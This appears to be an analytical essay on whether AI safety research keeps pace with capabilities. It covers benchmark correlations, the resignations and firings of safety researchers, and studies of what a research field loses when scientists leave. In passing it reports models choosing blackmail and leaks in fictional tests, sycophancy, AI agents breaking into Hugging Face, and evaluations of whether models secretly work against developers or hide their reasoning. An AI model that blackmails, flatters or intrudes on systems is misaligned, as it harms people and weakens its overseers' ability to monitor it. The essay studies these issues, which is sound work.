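Critics have long complained that safety research also advances capabilities, and their standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It attracted paying customers, and AI companies spent the revenue on more chips, so critics concluded that it was product development labeled as safety research.

Anthropic replied to critics in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was safety research. Later methods such as Constitutional AI built on it, and it made models honest and cooperative enough to help with alignment work. Anthropic also hoped that if alignment made products more valuable, other developers would invest in it. Even if all of this is true, the critics may still be right that RLHF sped up capability progress. It is harder to tell how much sooner useful chatbots arrived because safety researchers worked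 on them. A commercial company would surely have found some way to make its model follow instructions, but perhaps a year or two later.

Safety research can speed up deployment without making a model more capable. If Anthropic holds back releases until safety measures are ready, as its stock-market filing suggests, a team that finishes those measures a month early may bring a release forward by a month. Automated research could have the same effect, since a company that can fix ten known faults over a weekend has less reason to delay a release. Releasing earlier does no harm if the fixes work and the known faults are the dangerous ones, but if the worst fault is one that nobody has a test for, the public is exposed to it sooner.

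Spillover from capability research to safety is easier to measure than the reverse, because anyone can check whether more capable models score better on safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this for 26 chat models, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral. They applied principal component analysis to the models' results on a dozen capability benchmarks to find the single scale along which the models differed most. That scale captured about 71 percent of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the results on each safety benchmark, with every safety benchmark arranged so that higher meant safer.

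| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions (used to study scalable oversight) | 0.78 |
| GCG | Resists one automated kind of jailbreak | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

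Pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68, so a safety benchmark with a 0.8 correlation with capability is hardly distinct from a capability benchmark. Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. A company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

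The choice of metric can determine whether capability progress looks like safety progress. A well-calibrated model is right on 70 percent of the answers to which it assigns 70 percent confidence. One common metric, the Brier score, adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by becoming more accurate while remaining just as overconfident. Among language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a metric that isolates calibration had a correlation of only 0.20.

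The meaning of a high correlation between benchmark scores and general capability depends on whether the benchmark measures what it claims to. If TruthfulQA really measures truthfulness, then models become more truthful as they become more capable, and safety researchers should work on something else. If it measures general knowledge, a higher score is little evidence of safety. In either case, the improvement isn't evidence that safety research is keeping pace. Ren and colleagues recommend concentrating on problems that stronger models won't solve on their own. Their study compares different models, so it can't show whether a particular safety method also makes a model more capable, as critics say reinforcement learning from human feedback does.

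Later studies, on newer models and on what models do rather than what they know, mostly find that capability helps less than the 2024 correlations might suggest. The clearest example is *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), in which 18 open models of very different sizes wrote plans for a robot to carry out. The share of plans that a robot could execute ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 percent and rose steeply with model size, while the share that showed an intention to avoid danger rose only from 37.6 to 56.9 percent. A plan counts as safe only if it is both executable and careful, so a model that goes from half of its plans being executable to all of them can double its safety score without becoming any more careful.

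In other tests of behaviour, too, more capable models were not consistently safer. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models misuse dangerous abilities, the correlation between general capability and safety was about 0.10. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights in concrete situations, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on avoiding harm. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that among 21 models, those with more general knowledge tended to score lower on refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44.

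None of these correlations is fixed. Wang and colleagues saw a trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models, but it disappeared when they had 18. The correlations can also change from one generation of models to the next. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the larger of two Gemini 2.5 models was more sycophantic than the smaller one, but in Gemini 3.0 the larger was slightly less so, probably because the training had changed. Within one family, larger models can have less of one fault and more of another. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites an experiment with Qwen models that interpret images, in which a tenfold increase in size cut one kind of error from 27.5 to 4.7 percent but raised sycophancy about images from 72.4 to 95.3 percent.

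Many safety scores are also hard to interpret. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had already criticised developers in 2024 for reporting a version of BBQ that mostly tracks capability. Desai and colleagues note that two years later, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

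As a model becomes more capable, it makes fewer mistakes from misunderstanding a question or not knowing a fact. But greater capability doesn't by itself make the model less inclined to flatter its user or break a rule, and it may make the model better at both. Capability progress therefore reduces the first kind of problem but leaves safety researchers to solve the second, which includes most of what careful researchers fear.

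### Research that needs years in sequence

Some researchers defend safety work that also advances capabilities by arguing that it advances alignment more. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its theoretical work on alignment, rejects this defense in *A note about differential technological development*. He argues that alignment may need years of thought in sequence more than it needs additional researchers, and that every capability advance leaves less time for that thought.

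He makes the point with invented numbers. Suppose that aligning AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people are available. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If a project brings AGI forward by two years, only 24 years are left and the long pieces will not be finished, even if the project also completed all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

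Soares thinks that research on how current models behave is divisible, since a thousand people can do it at once, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is sequential. He compares the sequential work to general relativity, which he doubts a large team could have produced quickly. Sometimes a field has to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with its half-finished ideas and can move beyond them. If he is right, the enormous growth in safety papers since 2020 has mostly gone into the wrong part of the problem. Agent foundations, the kind of theory he has in mind, has hardly grown.

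The weak point of Soares's toy model is its assumption that the longest indivisible piece of alignment research takes 25 years. Nobody has measured how long such a piece takes, or shown that one exists. If it takes three years, losing two years matters much less, and the divisible work may be the bottleneck. Anthropic is in effect betting that repeated experiments on real models will solve alignment without a conceptual revolution. Soares's model describes what happens if that bet fails, but it can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

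A commenter on the same note raised a different objection, that the most important period is the one between people roughly understanding how to build AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence. In this view, keeping systems close to the limit of what is technically possible might lengthen that period. If developers hold back for years while knowledge and chips accumulate, whoever finally goes ahead could make a sudden leap. Early capability work would then leave less time now but more later, when researchers have something close to the dangerous system to study. Soares doubts that much time will be left at that point.

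Capability research may also have steps that can't be sped up. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that adding researchers helps only to the extent that they can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. These limits would slow both safety and capability research, which would help safety keep pace if capability research has the longer sequential steps. The paper also mentions that teams of AI agents could ease the limits by letting one project use far more computing power at once. Such teams would probably help most with work that is easy to divide.

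In principle, AI could shorten even the sequential work, because a machine that thinks faster than a person could do 25 years of thinking in less time. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, though fast, never abandoned a failing approach and started again, which Soares thinks the long sequential work requires.

Suppose AI speeds up capability research fourfold and safety research twofold. A year's worth of capability progress then takes three months, during which safety researchers do what used to take them six months. Although they work twice as fast as before, they get only half as much done before each new level of capability arrives. In general, if capability research runs *c* times as fast as before and safety research *s* times as fast, each year's worth of capability progress comes with 12 × *s*/*c* months' worth of safety research, measured at the old pace.

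A twofold speed-up in safety research could be an overestimate. Suppose that half of safety research consists of tasks with a clear score and half consists of judgement that AI can't yet speed up. If AI does the first half four times as fast, a year's work takes 7.5 months (1.5 for the first half and 6 for the second), which is only a 1.6-fold speed-up. Even if AI did the first half instantly, the second would still take six months, so the speed-up would be twofold. If capability research sped up fourfold, safety research that can't be hurried at all would get only three months for each year's worth of capability progress.

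Equal speed-ups would solve only part of the problem. If safety and capability research both ran four times as fast, safety researchers would still do a year's worth of work for each year's worth of capability progress, but that progress would take only three months. Legislators could not pass laws four times as fast, and new researchers would take as long to train as they do now.

The ratio depends partly on choices, because developers can assign more of their automated researchers to safety, and people can build good tests that turn some matters of judgement into measurable tasks. Automated researchers cost $4 an hour, so developers can afford to run many of them. People who can build a trustworthy test, or tell whether a result means anything, are much scarcer, and a safety team loses some of them when careful researchers resign.

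## Who has left, and what became of their work

Since May 2024, a series of researchers have resigned from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, most of them publicly criticizing how AI companies handle risk. Most worked on safety, although Jacob Coxon, the best known, did not. The table lists eight of them.

| Person | Employer and work | Left | Reason given | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
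| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI: chief scientist, co-led the Superalignment team (safety) | May 2024 | Disagreement over safety research, by press accounts | Started a rival company, SSI |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI: co-led the Superalignment team (safety) | May 2024 | Leadership's priorities; too little computing power | Joined Anthropic to do similar work; OpenAI closed the team |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic: led safeguards research (safety) | February 2026 | Pressure to set values aside; a world "in peril" | Planned to study poetry |
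| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI: researcher on problems AI might create | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Published her reasons in the *New York Times* |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic: model training, then research infrastructure (capability) | About August 2026 | Doubt that Anthropic makes the world better off | Published an open letter in November |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic: pretraining (capability) | September 2026 | A reckless race to self-improving AI | Said he was leaving the industry |
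| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind: safety and alignment (safety) | September 2026 | Capabilities are outrunning alignment | Called on companies to coordinate and slow down |
| David Robinson | OpenAI: safety transparency lead (safety) | September 2026 | A culture that fixes problems only after they occur | Chose to press for change from outside |

The resignations of Coxon and Zarkesh took nobody away from safety research. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes Coxon as a researcher in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He had come from OpenAI and spent only four months at Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors,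 but he feared that pressure to race would make companies skip steps. Zarkesh had been at Anthropic since October 2024. The letter partly records what Zarkesh came to think after leaving, since Zarkesh became surer of some criticisms only then, during hundreds of conversations with people at other companies and in AI safety.

Chughtai is the clearest case of a safety researcher who left because he thought safety research was falling behind. The news site Asianet Newsable quotes him as calling current knowledge of how to train AI systems that want what people want "extremely rudimentary". Robinson wrote the public reports on risks and safeguards that came with each of OpenAI's major models, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. He wants AI companies to have the backup systems and slow, careful planning of a nuclear power station. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former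 OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thinks he should have stayed to fight for this, but also thinks OpenAI moved too fast for him to succeed.

Hitzig resigned in the same week as Sharma, and Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* included both in a wave of departures over safety and ethics. But her essay was about advertising. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that a business built on those conversations would learn to manipulate users. Someone can hold that view without expecting AI to cause a catastrophe, so her resignation is weak evidence of how people who do expect one are behaving.

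Punto Informatico also names Robert O'Callahan and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind and Joe Benton of Anthropic among those who left after Coxon. It describes the group as researchers and safety staff but doesn't give each person's job, so it isn't clear which of the three worked on safety.

OpenAI has also closed three teams with a safety mission in less than two years: Superalignment in May 2024, Miles Brundage's AGI readiness team in October 2024, and Mission Alignment in February 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* shows that the company still had a safety team and alignment researchers in the autumn of 2026.

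### Leike took his agenda with him

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The team published its first results that December, on a method called weak-to-strong generalisation. A weak model labels the training examples for a stronger one, and the researchers check whether the stronger model outperforms the weak one. The weak model stands in for a human supervising a superintelligence.

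Leike resigned five months later. In posts reproduced in Instapundit's *SKYNET SMILES*, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time. His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, he said, and the research was becoming harder to do. Lazzaro (2024) says in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised.

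Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month. He said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research, and Lazzaro thought the job sounded almost identical to Leike's old one. The interruption was therefore short, at least for Leike. In 2026, Chen and colleagues, two of whom work with Anthropic, ran an experiment in automated alignment research of the kind Leike described, though it might have happened without him.

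Leike's agenda survived much better than his team did. OpenAI had already fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the team, in April 2024. William Saunders, who had managed some of the Superalignment work, resigned that year and compared OpenAI to the Titanic, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, left after losing trust in its leadership and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company. He went on to lead the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used.

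Leike's move to Anthropic may even have helped the field as a whole. He had complained of too little computing power at OpenAI, so the same research could have gone faster at Anthropic if it gave him more. OpenAI was still worse off, because it lost both leaders of its main project on superintelligence and then gave up the project.

### Sharma left research

Sharma had worked at Anthropic since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025. According to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Sharma said he had studied why models flatter their users, developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and written one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He said his last project was about how AI assistants might "distort our humanity".

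On 9 February 2026 he posted his resignation letter. He wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic but had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the company, how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions. He hoped to take a degree in poetry. In a later post quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, he said he was moving back to Britain and would become "invisible for a period of time".

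The letter is weak evidence about safety at Anthropic, though journalists reported it as a warning about AI. Sharma gave no example of a decision where the company set its values aside, and he said the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. A researcher who felt he had finished what he came to do and wanted a different life might have written much the same letter.

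His completed research remained useful after he left. Sycophancy, for instance, was one of the ten faults that Chen and colleagues had Claude try to remove later that year. Safety research lost whatever he would have done next, and unlike Leike, he did not plan to do it elsewhere. Coxon also said he was leaving AI, but his departure took a worker from capability research.

Sharma was unusual even among the people who left Anthropic around that time. PC Gamer names three others, including the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro, and all three seemed to be staying in or near the AI industry.

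### The researchers OpenAI fired

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. Safety research at the company shrinks whether researchers resign or are fired, but a dismissal is the employer's decision, so these three don't belong in a count of researchers who left out of caution.

All three worked on safety or alignment, and much of their recent work concerned the chain of thought, the written notes in which a model reasons before it acts. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to read these notes. OpenAI then changed the design of its models so that they could think for longer before writing each piece of text. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, this seems to make the models more capable but may make their reasoning harder to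 follow. Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The most detailed account of the firings is a *Wall Street Journal* report, reprinted as Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the story. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and, according to Balesni, named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week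 later OpenAI fired the three in separate meetings at the same hour.

Each gives a different account of OpenAI's reasons. Korbak says his job included communicating with METR, and OpenAI objected to how he had done it. Balesni says the company thought he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. Wang says the only reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

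OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. The company said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what they described in their open letter, but did not say what the breach was. It also said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

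Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the accusations "now seem to be false". He thinks, without citing evidence, that OpenAI was probably angry about the leak and fired people close to it to make a point. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers deny being the source of The Information's story. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the publication. These denials may well be true, but they come from the people under suspicion.

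OpenAI's public accusation also covers more than leaking to a journalist, so the researchers could have broken a rule about discussing the company's work with outsiders even if they had nothing to do with the story. But OpenAI has asked the public to take its word for a breach it won't describe, and Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated against its critics would have good reason to deny having done so. The accusations are unproven, which is a weaker claim than Alexander's.

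OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* covers the dismissals of Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on the Superalignment team before moving to work on reasoning. In that case, too, the public did not learn at first what the men had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner has since said that OpenAI told him exactly what it fired him for, and that this was a pretext for punishing him after he took security concerns to the board. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may have explained so little in 2026 because being specific in Aschenbrenner's case had made it look worse.

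Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers and keep the company's pause on its models until there was independent oversight, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether its models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt could be detected. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

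Outside evaluation has therefore continued without Korbak, and METR has hired Greenblatt. The future of the agreement on readable reasoning is less certain. OpenAI says preserving people's ability to monitor frontier models requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. But Balesni, who had been working on that commitment with other companies, can no longer press for it from inside.

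### The missing attrition rate

*OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports the best general figures on staff turnover, which come from the venture capital firm SignalFire. SignalFire estimated that Anthropic still employed 80 percent of the people it had hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were also eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favor.

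These figures fit Zarkesh's remark that few people leave Anthropic, but they cover all staff. An engineer who moves to Anthropic may want to work on safety, earn more, or work on a better coding model. Safety researchers could be leaving much faster or much more slowly than their colleagues without visibly changing the company's total.

The figures can be used to estimate how many safety researchers would leave through ordinary turnover. Suppose the technical safety researchers in the 2025 headcount for Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were all recent hires who left at the same rate as everyone else. Anthropic would lose eight of its 40, DeepMind about seven of its 30 and OpenAI five of its 15. That is roughly 20 people, several times the number of safety researchers in the table, without anyone resigning over catastrophic risk.

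The attrition rate for safety staff is the number who leave in a year divided by the average number employed that year. A list of public resignations doesn't show how many left, because it includes only people who made their reasons public and whom journalists noticed. Landymore mentions Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who criticised OpenAI in an internal message before he left but did not publish a letter as Sharma did. The list also includes people who never worked on safety, such as Coxon.

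Publicity also affects the timing. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, which gave reporters reason to look for the next resignation and to include older ones in the same story. The cluster in September 2026 could mean that the Hugging Face break-in persuaded more researchers to leave, or that departures that would once have gone unnoticed became news. Probably both happened, but the list can't show how much each contributed.

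The number of people employed is just as uncertain. If OpenAI had 15 technical safety researchers, as guessed in the 2025 headcount, firing three removed a fifth of them; if it had 60, firing three removed a twentieth. A company could quickly work out its attrition rate from its own payroll once it had decided who counts as safety staff.

Even an accurate attrition rate would not count people who join safety teams. Zarkesh says that Anthropic recently moved a substantial number of capability researchers to safety. If a company moves 20 people into safety while five safety researchers resign, it gains 15 safety researchers, even if newspapers report only the resignations.

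Most worried employees appear to have stayed. Before OpenAI fired her, Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10 percent of all staff at frontier companies. About ten of the people named here resigned in 2026, which is fewer than one for every hundred signers.

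## What a research field loses when people leave

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI safety research is lost when people leave, and a list of departures doesn't show it. Comparing teams that lost people with teams that didn't could mislead, because people tend to resign from teams that are already in trouble, and those teams might have done worse anyway. Economists have avoided this problem in other sciences by studying researchers who died suddenly or lost their posts when the Nazis came to power, since these losses were unrelated to how the researchers' work was going.

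### Collaborators of scientists who died

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) followed the 5,267 coauthors of 112 leading US life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research. They matched almost every coauthor with a scientist whose own star collaborator was still alive. The two had similar career lengths, trends in output before the death, and histories of working with their star. Any gap that opened between them afterwards was therefore probably due to the death.

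The coauthors' output, weighted by how often scientists cite the journals they published in, fell by about 8 percent relative to the comparison group. Excluding papers written with the star, it fell by about 5 percent. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear, and their output never recovered. Each star had 47 coauthors on average, so a 5 percent fall was equivalent to losing the work of a little over two of them, in addition to the star's own papers.

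Coauthors whose research topics were most similar to the star's lost the most output. The estimates imply that the quarter with the most overlap lost about 17 percent, and the rest between 6 and 7 percent. Whether the star had sat on a grant panel or worked at the same institution mattered far less. Losing a partner on current projects does not seem to be the main reason for the decline either, since the coauthors had last published with the star nine years earlier on average, and recent partners did only slightly worse than old ones. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the stars had been a source of ideas for a small group working on the same problems, though they call the evidence circumstantial.

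Parts of AI safety look like such a group. Very few AI safety conference papers are mainly about scheming or control, so the people who study these topics probably depend a good deal on each other's ideas. If one of the best researchers among them left, a 17 percent decline might be a better guess for their closest collaborators than 5 percent. The decline could also come sooner, because many safety projects last a few months. Life scientists typically renew their grants every three to five years, which may be why the decline among them took so long to show.

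Most resignations will do less damage than these deaths. The 112 scientists came from roughly the top 5 percent of their profession, and Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the death of an ordinary coauthor would have a similar effect. Someone who resigns can also hand over a project and answer former colleagues' questions, at least about work that isn't secret. Researchers also choose when to resign, and if they leave because they have run out of ideas, or because their employer won't give them the means to test the ideas they have, their colleagues lose less than they would from a sudden death.

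### Colleagues, students and departments in Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jews and people it considered politically unreliable from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934 it had dismissed 13.6 percent of the physicists at German universities, 13.1 percent of the chemists and 18.3 percent of the mathematicians. Some departments lost more than half of their staff, while others lost no one because they employed nobody the government wanted to remove. The economist Fabian Waldinger has used the unaffected departments as a comparison group in several studies. His estimates of the harm done by the dismissals depend on whose work he measured.

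Waldinger's working paper *Peer Effects in Science* (2009) tracked physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. Scientists who stayed in departments with many dismissals did not fall behind scientists in departments with none, even when he counted only colleagues in the same specialism, such as theoretical physics. The published version reports the same result. In the working paper, losing a coauthor of average quality did reduce a physicist's output by about 13 percent and a chemist's by 16.5 percent, but only if the two had published together in the previous four years. This doesn't fit well with *Superstar Extinction*, where old collaborators lost nearly as much as recent ones, so it remains unclear how much of the loss comes from missing ideas and how much from a broken working partnership.

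The losses among coauthors are a better guide to what happens inside a frontier company than the finding on colleagues, which suggests that people who merely share a building with the leaver will carry on as before. German scientists could work with anyone they liked, and many of their collaborations crossed departments. Researchers who study an unreleased model can often discuss it only with people inside the company, so their colleagues and their coauthors are largely the same people.

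The dismissals greatly harmed students. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) examined the careers of 690 people who received doctorates in mathematics from German universities between 1923 and 1938. The dismissed professors made up 18.3 percent of the mathematics faculty but had produced 46.8 percent of its papers, weighted by citations. Göttingen, one of the two leading departments, lost ten of its 17 professors. David Hilbert, its most famous mathematician, told the Nazi education minister that there was really no mathematics left there.

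To estimate how much a better faculty helps students, Waldinger compared the change in students' prospects in departments where the dismissals had lowered average faculty quality with the change in departments where they had not. The table gives the effect of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation, a measure of how much departments typically differ.

| Outcome for doctoral students | Average for all students | Effect of a better faculty |
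|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Wrote something that others later cited | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Citations over a lifetime | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, roughly half the average in every row. Times Higher Education reports that the students whose careers suffered most had been working with highly cited professors. Established scientists seem to need their old supervisors much less. In *Superstar Extinction*, coauthors who had trained under the star but had faculty posts by the time the star died did no worse afterward than other coauthors.

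Lost supervision probably matters more in AI safety than in most sciences, because a fast-growing field consists largely of beginners. If the number of researchers grows by 21 percent a year and nobody leaves, 44 percent of them will have joined within the past three years. Few people have enough experience to tell these newcomers which problems are worth their time. When an experienced researcher gives up research, the effect on the newcomers' work may not show for years. The harm is smaller if the supervisor only changes employer. German students could hardly stay in touch with a professor who had fled to Turkey or the United States, but a researcher who moves from OpenAI to a non-profit across town can keep advising beginners, except about confidential work.

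Whole departments also suffered lasting harm. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the effects of the dismissals with those of the Allied bombing of German universities. Losing 10 percent of its human capital, meaning its scientists and their skills, lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower in the long run. The same percentage loss of physical capital, such as buildings and laboratories, lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect faded.

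A department could decline even if its remaining professors published as much as ever, because it had lost the dismissed professors' work and they were hard to replace. There were few suitable candidates without a post, and state governments didn't want to pay a new professor's salary on top of the dismissed professor's pension, so it usually took years to fill a vacancy.

AI companies can hire much faster, but a company that replaces a safety researcher by hiring someone from METR has restored its own team, not the field. Equipment also matters far more in AI than it did to a mathematician in 1933. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, note that economists usually recommend investing in people and knowledge to make research more productive, partly because of the studies by Azoulay and Waldinger. That advice is incomplete for safety research on the largest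 models, because even excellent researchers can't run the experiments without enough computing power. Jan Leike complained about this problem when he left OpenAI.

### Whether newcomers fill the gap

A prominent scientist's death can be an opportunity for people in the field who were not collaborators. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened to research topics after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. For each paper from a scientist's last five years as head of a laboratory, they treated the articles most similar in content as a small subfield. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive.

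After a star's death, their former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so the total rose by about 5 percent, although a rise of that size could be due to chance. The total excludes the star's own papers, so the rise doesn't mean that a subfield produces more after its leader dies.

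The extra papers came mostly from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They drew on recent ideas from elsewhere, and a disproportionate number of their papers became highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The stars apparently did little to keep outsiders out, since only three of the 452 had served on the main grant panels in their last five years, and another three had edited journals.

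Probably not many outsiders are waiting for leading AI safety researchers to leave. The number of safety papers at major conferences roughly doubled every year between 2020 and 2025 while those leaders were still there, so newcomers can evidently enter the popular topics already, and departures would free up little extra room. Work on unreleased models is harder to enter because companies control access to them, and a resignation doesn't change that. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over when research depends on expensive equipment, and they leave open whether their findings apply to industrial research. They found effects of similar size in subfields with many clinical trials, which need a lot of infrastructure, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

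Few outsiders have the training to continue theoretical work such as agent foundations, even though it needs no frontier model. A leading figure can also be useful to a field this young. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that control over who enters may help a new field at first, because people build on each other's work more easily when they share assumptions and methods.

The newcomers in the life sciences did not publish more in total, but wrote more about the dead star scientist's topic and less about their own. This may have been a modest gain at best for medicine as a whole. For AI safety, the gain would depend on what the newcomers did before. Safety research would gain all the work of those who came from capabilities research, while those who came from another safety problem would expand one part of the field at the expense of another.

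### Changing employer and giving up research

Unlike scientists who died, many dismissed scientists continued their work in another country. The largest group of dismissed German mathematicians ended up in the United States. One of them, Richard Courant, left Göttingen and founded an institute at New York University that is still named after him. Waldinger's results for departments are therefore a reasonable guide to what a company loses when researchers leave, but they overstate what the field loses if those researchers find work elsewhere.

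*Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2022) found that dismissed Jewish academics were more likely to emigrate if they had more ties to colleagues who had emigrated in 1933 and 1934. The stakes are far lower for AI researchers, but earlier leavers seem to help later ones in a similar way. Former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic, which gave Leike a place to continue his research.

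The field loses far less research when people change employers than when they give up research. Suppose 30 safety researchers each lose three months of work while changing employers. The field loses 7.5 person-years of work, once. If the same 30 stop doing research, as Mrinank Sharma apparently did, the field loses 30 person-years every year until enough new people arrive to make up for them.

The three months don't include the loss of what researchers have to leave behind. A mathematician could continue a proof in New York with little more than paper and a library. Someone who leaves a frontier company loses access to its code, unpublished results and unreleased models, and may have much less computing power at the new employer. Some research can't continue under those conditions, and the person has to find a different problem.

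Unwritten knowledge is also easily lost. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay and colleagues note that techniques often stay partly unwritten long after their discovery and are passed on within close teams. In AI safety, this knowledge would include why a promising method failed, or which odd result was really a bug. The former employer keeps the files but may have nobody left who can interpret them, and the researcher may remember the answer but have promised not to share it. The field can therefore lose what a person knows while that person still works in it. It is uncertain how serious this loss is, because neither the American nor the German study found that scientists were hurt more by losing someone who had worked nearby.

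A move can also help the field, because a researcher whose results used to stay inside one company might publish them at a university or non-profit, where every other safety team can use them. The studies of the life sciences and German mathematics can't show how large that gain would be, because the scientists in them had been publishing all along.

### How long recovery takes

The example below uses invented losses. It starts from the 2025 estimate of 600 technical safety researchers and the 21 percent yearly growth fitted to that count.

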